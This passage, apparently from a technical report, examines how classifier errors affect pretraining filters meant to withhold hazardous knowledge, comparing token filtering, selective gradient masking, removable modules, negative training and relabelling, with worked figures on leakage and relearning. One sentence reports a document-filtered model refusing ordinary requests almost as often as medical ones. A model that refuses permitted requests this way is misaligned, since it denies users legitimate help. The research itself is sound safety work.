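### The pattern across cutoffs

All of these measurements are more informative when taken at several cutoffs than at one. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, deliberately over-filtered in both of their main versions, so their results are little evidence of what milder filtering would have achieved.

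A Goodhart effect shows up when the filter's own score keeps improving as the cutoff gets stricter, but an independent measure stalls or gets worse. In an invented example, an unfiltered model produces 800 explicitly harmful texts and 200 obliquely harmful ones in every 10,000 outputs. Three increasingly strict filters remove 50%, 90% and 99% of the explicit training text, but only 5%, 10% and 20% of the oblique text. The model's output of each kind is assumed to fall by the same percentages, and the classifier to flag 95% of explicit outputs, 5% of oblique ones and no harmless ones.

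| Filter | Explicit outputs | Oblique outputs | Harmful according to people | Flagged by the filter's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 770 |
| Mild | 400 | 190 | 590 | 390 |
| Medium | 80 | 180 | 260 | 85 |
| Strict | 8 | 160 | 168 | 16 |

The classifier's count of harmful outputs and the human count both fall steeply up to the medium filter. The strict filter then cuts the classifier's count by another 81% but the human count by only 35%, and 95% of the harmful outputs that remain are oblique. The classifier's count implies that the strict filter is a nearly fiftyfold improvement over no filter, but the real improvement is about sixfold. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the medium and strict filters, people would need to rate about 3,900 randomly chosen outputs from each model.

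False positives can also cause a stall. A second detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 of every 10,000 outputs even if none are harmful, so its count stops falling once harmful outputs are rarer than false positives. Reading the flagged outputs shows whether this is the cause. A reversal, such as the rise and fall in accuracy that Gao found with quality filters, is harder to attribute to other causes if each model trained on the same amount of text and a second training run gives the same result.

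## Limiting the damage from classifier errors

The effect of a classifier's errors on the trained model depends partly on how developers use the scores. They can delete whole documents or individual tokens, confine what the model learns from flagged text to parameters they later erase, or train the model to predict flagged text badly.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two researchers compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering:

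- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the training loss, so the model reads them as context without learning to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

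A small classifier trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.894 on web documents. The document classifier had a higher F1 of 0.941, but only half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. A document filter can therefore classify nearly every document correctly and still delete as much non-medical text as medical text.

To compare the filters fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the cutoffs so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus. Among models with the same loss on medical papers, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers, so token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

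In their other experiments, they set each classifier's cutoff at its highest F1 and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}.$$

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. This is a slowdown of over 7,000×, compared with about 30× for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

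The 7,000-fold slowdown is less exact than it looks. Compute in these runs grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about 1/890 as much as the largest. Reaching 7,000 therefore seems to require extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model. The gap between 7,000 and 30 also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering tokens, because two classifiers at their highest F1 can differ in recall.

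Loss may also overstate how well loss masking works, because masking acts on the loss directly, so the researchers tested the largest models on questions too. On two medical exam benchmarks, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but their scores did not noticeably drop outside medicine and biology. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the models' answers to common health questions, token filtering had made correct answers roughly ten to twenty times rarer. Asked how adults get botulism, one model answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute. Document filtering had a milder effect.

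Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-removal result seems to conflict with the finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a removed subject is easier because the model only has to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text.

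### Randomly flipped labels

To measure how much label errors matter, Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier's verdicts and flipped each one with probability $r$. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the resulting error rate is

$$(1-a)(1-r) + ar.$$

Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%, and flipping 10% raises it to 18.8%. The reference labels were themselves noisy, so the classifier may have been right in some of the cases counted in the original 11%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective at suppressing medicine when the rate was low, but further errors made little difference once it was high.

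This might happen because the same number of new errors raises the share of medical tokens missed proportionally more for a good filter than for a bad one. If a filter misses a share $m$ of medical tokens, flipping a share $r$ of the labels raises the missed share to $m + r(1-2m)$. With $m$ at 2%, flipping 2% of labels raises it to 3.9%, nearly doubling the medical text the model learns from. With $m$ at 30%, the same flips raise it only to 30.8%.

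Random flips are milder than a real classifier's errors because they are spread evenly. If 5% of medical tokens get through at random, the model learns from scattered single tokens on every medical subject. If the classifier's misses are concentrated in one kind of text, such as patents, the model may see whole passages on a few subjects and learn those subjects well. This could easily go unnoticed in the average medical loss, since thorough knowledge of one drug hardly changes an average over all of medicine. Random false positives are also milder than real ones, since they never remove most of one subject.

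### Whether a lower cutoff can compensate

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if developers lower its cutoff and train a large enough model. The filter then removes nearly all medical text along with a lot of ordinary text, but a large model can still learn enough from the ordinary text that remains.

They tested this by masking the loss on increasing shares of the corpus and training models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, stricter filtering gave a better tradeoff between suppressing medicine and preserving other subjects. Stricter filtering also made the models worse at non-medical text, so developers would need more compute to recover the same general ability.

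However, this experiment used the paper's best classifier without flipping its labels, so it doesn't show that a lower cutoff can make up for a bad classifier. A lower cutoff could not have corrected the random flips, which happened after the cutoff was applied. With 5% of labels flipped, 5% of medical tokens would get through even if the cutoff flagged everything. A lower cutoff can catch harmful text that scored slightly too low, but developers would have to remove most of the corpus to catch harmful text that the classifier scores as plainly harmless.

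### Learning from poor labels

Developers may be able to filter tokens effectively without labeling each one accurately. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and gave each token the label of the text that contained it. Token classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse filters, although the gap grew with model size.

In another experiment, weak classifiers built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for stronger ones. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when classifying tokens but did consistently worse when classifying documents.

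The paper doesn't explain this difference. One possibility is that token classifiers have far more labels to learn from, so random mistakes average out. The main training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 labelled documents. Mistakes that affect a whole kind of text would not average out for either kind of classifier.

Developers also need good labels from the start of training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting to filter 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering throughout. Improving a classifier halfway through training would therefore recover only part of the benefit.

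It is unclear whether larger models tolerate more classifier error or less. In these experiments, filtering became more effective with scale, even with an imperfect classifier. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get through. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If that also holds for missed harmful text, a filter with fixed recall becomes less protective as the corpus grows, because it misses more documents.

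### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

When a filter misses a passage, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to limit what the finished model retains from such passages. Developers reserve some parameters for the unwanted subject, direct what the model learns from flagged text into those parameters, and erase them after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Igor Shilov and colleagues develop a version called selective gradient masking.

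Training normally alternates between a forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients that show how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. Selective gradient masking alters these passes according to the text's label.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as the unwanted subject | Normal | Gradients of the kept parameters set to zero | Removable |
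| Confidently labelled harmless | Removable parameters set to zero | Normal | Kept |
| Everything else | Normal | Normal | Both |

The model learns to work without the removable parameters from text the classifier confidently rates harmless. After training, the developers permanently set those parameters to zero. Cloud and colleagues' version instead blocks gradients as they pass through the model's activations. This also changes the gradients of other parameters and, according to Shilov and colleagues, disrupts learning more.

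Harmful text that the classifier misses usually falls under "everything else", so nothing forces the model to store its content in the removable parameters. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that most of it would be stored there anyway, which they call absorption. Once the removable parameters help predict a subject, the model relies on them for new text about it, and training on that text then mainly changes those same parameters.

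Shilov and colleagues found some evidence of this. Relative to their size, the removable parameters received much larger gradients from the unwanted text than from other text, even when the training program masked nothing. But the kept parameters received gradients of similar size from both, so gradient size cannot fully explain why so little knowledge seems to leak.

### How much missed text leaks

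They measured leakage with the English and Spanish stories described earlier. Their largest model had 64 million parameters, and in each layer they made 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units removable. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, then compared the finished model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

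When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for ordinary filtering. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

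Shilov and colleagues also varied the recall and false-positive rate of the simulated classifier. When recall was below 100%, selective gradient masking generally removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, and the advantage was especially large when recall was between 40% and 80%. It also usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, particularly when the classifier was accurate. The model still loses what it learned from harmless text that the classifier flags, because that text changes only the parameters that the developers erase.

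The Spanish stories are a favourable test because unlabelled Spanish looks just like labelled Spanish, whereas the harmful text that a real classifier misses tends to differ from what it catches. If a missed patent describes something harmful only indirectly, for example, the model might learn it mostly through its kept parameters because it differs from the labelled examples. The simulated errors also never put Spanish in the confidently harmless group, where it would change only the kept parameters, but a real classifier can confidently mistake harmful text for harmless text.

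An experiment on Wikipedia, which used labels from the site's own topic classifier, had more realistic errors. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result. Higher values are better for biology and worse for the other subjects.

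| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

(The negative values mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they spent the same compute on more general text.)

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it damaged knowledge of related subjects much more than the weak filter did, even though both models trained on the articles about those subjects. Absorption probably draws harmless knowledge into the removable parameters when that knowledge is close enough to the unwanted subject. A developer who uses the method to contain weapons text that the classifier missed could therefore lose some of the model's toxicology knowledge, even if the classifier flagged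 no toxicology text.

The model's knowledge of biology was also hard to restore. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 85 million for the weakly filtered one. After RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on an unwanted subject, only 13 million were needed. When the models compared had equal general ability at the start, the one trained with selective gradient masking took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the method had removed some knowledge only superficially.

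These models were far too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so all the evidence comes from loss. Biology also made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, probably much more than the share of weapons information in a web corpus. With fewer flagged examples, the removable parameters might not learn the subject well enough to absorb the text the classifier misses.

### Removable modules for several subjects

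Developers could also keep the removable parameters for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers. The main version of selective gradient masking is a poor fit for this because, even before erasure, its model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 85% less compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method designed for this use, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

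GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the main part of the layer, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. Text about virology turns on the virology module and always changes it. On a chosen share of virology batches, the shared parameters change too, which helps the model learn the subject but confines it less strictly. During some general batches, training also turns on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

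After training, developers switch off the modules that a given user should not have. Four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each version.

In an experiment with tagged children's stories, GRAM reached 95% of the unfiltered model's effective compute on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 96% for separate filtered models. The researchers also trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

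Most of these results show that GRAM can match filtering when the labels are good. The restricted text came from labelled sources, such as arXiv categories and a repository of biomedical papers, so its labels were probably much cleaner than a web classifier's. Roland and colleagues also report that GRAM removed subjects far better than filtering when the data was only partly labelled. This agrees with the low leakage in the Spanish experiment, but missing labels are a milder problem than a classifier that consistently misses one kind of text.

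Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes its results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the largest systems, and the evaluations measure next-token prediction instead of performance on practical tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

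### Training against the flagged text

The medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi included a method, DETER, that uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. DETER trains the model on the same corpus that their ordinary filter produces. After every 50 normal training steps, it takes one step that updates the parameters to increase the loss on the most medical of the removed documents, which contain 5% of the original corpus's tokens.

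After pretraining, the researchers counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They applied RMU to the document-filtered models.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
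| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER made relearning take 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, but this was still only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. DETER raised the loss on general text only slightly, but it hurt performance on biology somewhat more than document filtering did.

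In DETER, the model learns from harmful documents that the classifier misses, and the negative steps counteract this only if their effect spreads to documents outside the negative set. When the classifier wrongly flags a useful document, the model loses that document and may also train against it. Limiting the negative examples to the highest-scoring documents should help if the classifier is most reliable at high scores. In the SafeLM audit, however, Claude judged most documents in the top category benign.

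This problem is worse for rare subjects. If only 0.1% of a corpus is harmful, a negative set covering 5% of the corpus must be almost entirely harmless, so developers would need a much smaller and more carefully checked set.

Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier, so their results don't show how quickly false positives would damage the model. The same classifier also chose the web documents for some of their evaluations, although they also used separate medical papers and benchmarks. They found that limiting the negative steps to medical tokens within each document reduced the damage to biology but made medicine easier to relearn.

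### Relabelling, combining and annotating

Developers can also reduce errors without changing how the model learns, for example by having a stronger model relabel the documents that the first classifier flags. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 documents, the filter removed 9,000 harmful documents and 19,800 harmless ones. If the stronger model labels 95% of those harmful documents and 10% of the harmless ones as harmful, the pipeline removes 8,550 harmful documents and 1,980 harmless ones. This restores 17,820 harmless documents but lets another 450 harmful ones through.

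Developers can use this gain in precision to lower the first cutoff. Suppose the first classifier now catches 98% of harmful documents and flags 10% of harmless ones. With the same relabelling rates, the pipeline removes 9,310 harmful documents and 9,900 harmless ones, an improvement on both counts. The stronger model has to process 108,800 documents, about 11% of the corpus. It also has to be accurate on real flagged documents, and inaccuracy there may have been the problem with Anthropic's two-step filter.

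Combining classifiers can reduce either false positives or false negatives, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose two classifiers each have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent within each class.

| Rule | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| Remove if either flags | 100 | 39,204 |
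| Remove only if both flag | 1,900 | 396 |

Real classifiers share some blind spots. If the first classifier misses 1,000 harmful documents and the second catches only half of them, removing everything that either flags leaves 500, compared with 100 if the second caught 90%. As in an audit, the second classifier is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first.

Averaging the scores of several classifiers reduces regressional Goodhart in quality filters. In the earlier model, where quality and noise have equal variance, keeping the top 2% of text by one score gave a mean quality of 1.71. Keeping the top 2% by the average of two scores with independent noise raises this to 1.98. Averaging does not reduce errors that both classifiers share, such as a preference for Wikipedia's style.

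False positives do little harm when flagged text is annotated instead of deleted, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. But the model still learns any hazardous facts in the text, so annotation suits shaping behaviour better than withholding weapons knowledge.

The drawbacks in the table below come from different models and subjects, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Token filtering and careful relabelling are probably the safest places to start for weapons information, because they reduce the loss of harmless text without requiring the model to learn the dangerous subject first.

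| Measure | Which error it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the harm cutoff | Missed text that scored slightly too low | More harmless text lost and worse general performance for the same compute |
| Filter tokens | Harmless text lost around harmful passages, and short harmful passages missed in ordinary documents | A token classifier, and gaps in the text if developers remove the tokens |
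| Mask gradients selectively | Damage from missed text that resembles flagged text | About 5% of compute in the Wikipedia experiment, and damage to related subjects |
| Add removable modules (GRAM) | Damage from unlabelled text, according to early results | Extra parameters and a more complicated training run |
| Train against flagged text (DETER) | Possibly some damage from missed text, if the suppression spreads to it | Extra training steps and greater damage from false positives |
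| Relabel flagged text | Wrongly removed text, and also missed text if developers lower the first cutoff | Running a stronger model on every flagged document, and some harmful text restored by mistake |
| Remove text that either of two classifiers flags | Missed text | A second classifier and more harmless text lost |
| Remove text only if both classifiers flag it | Wrongly removed text | A second classifier and more harmful text missed |
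| Use a random cutoff, as for GPT-3 | Complete loss of a kind of text that the classifier always scores badly | Some unwanted text kept on purpose |
| Annotate flagged text | Damage from false positives | The model still learns any hazardous facts in the text |
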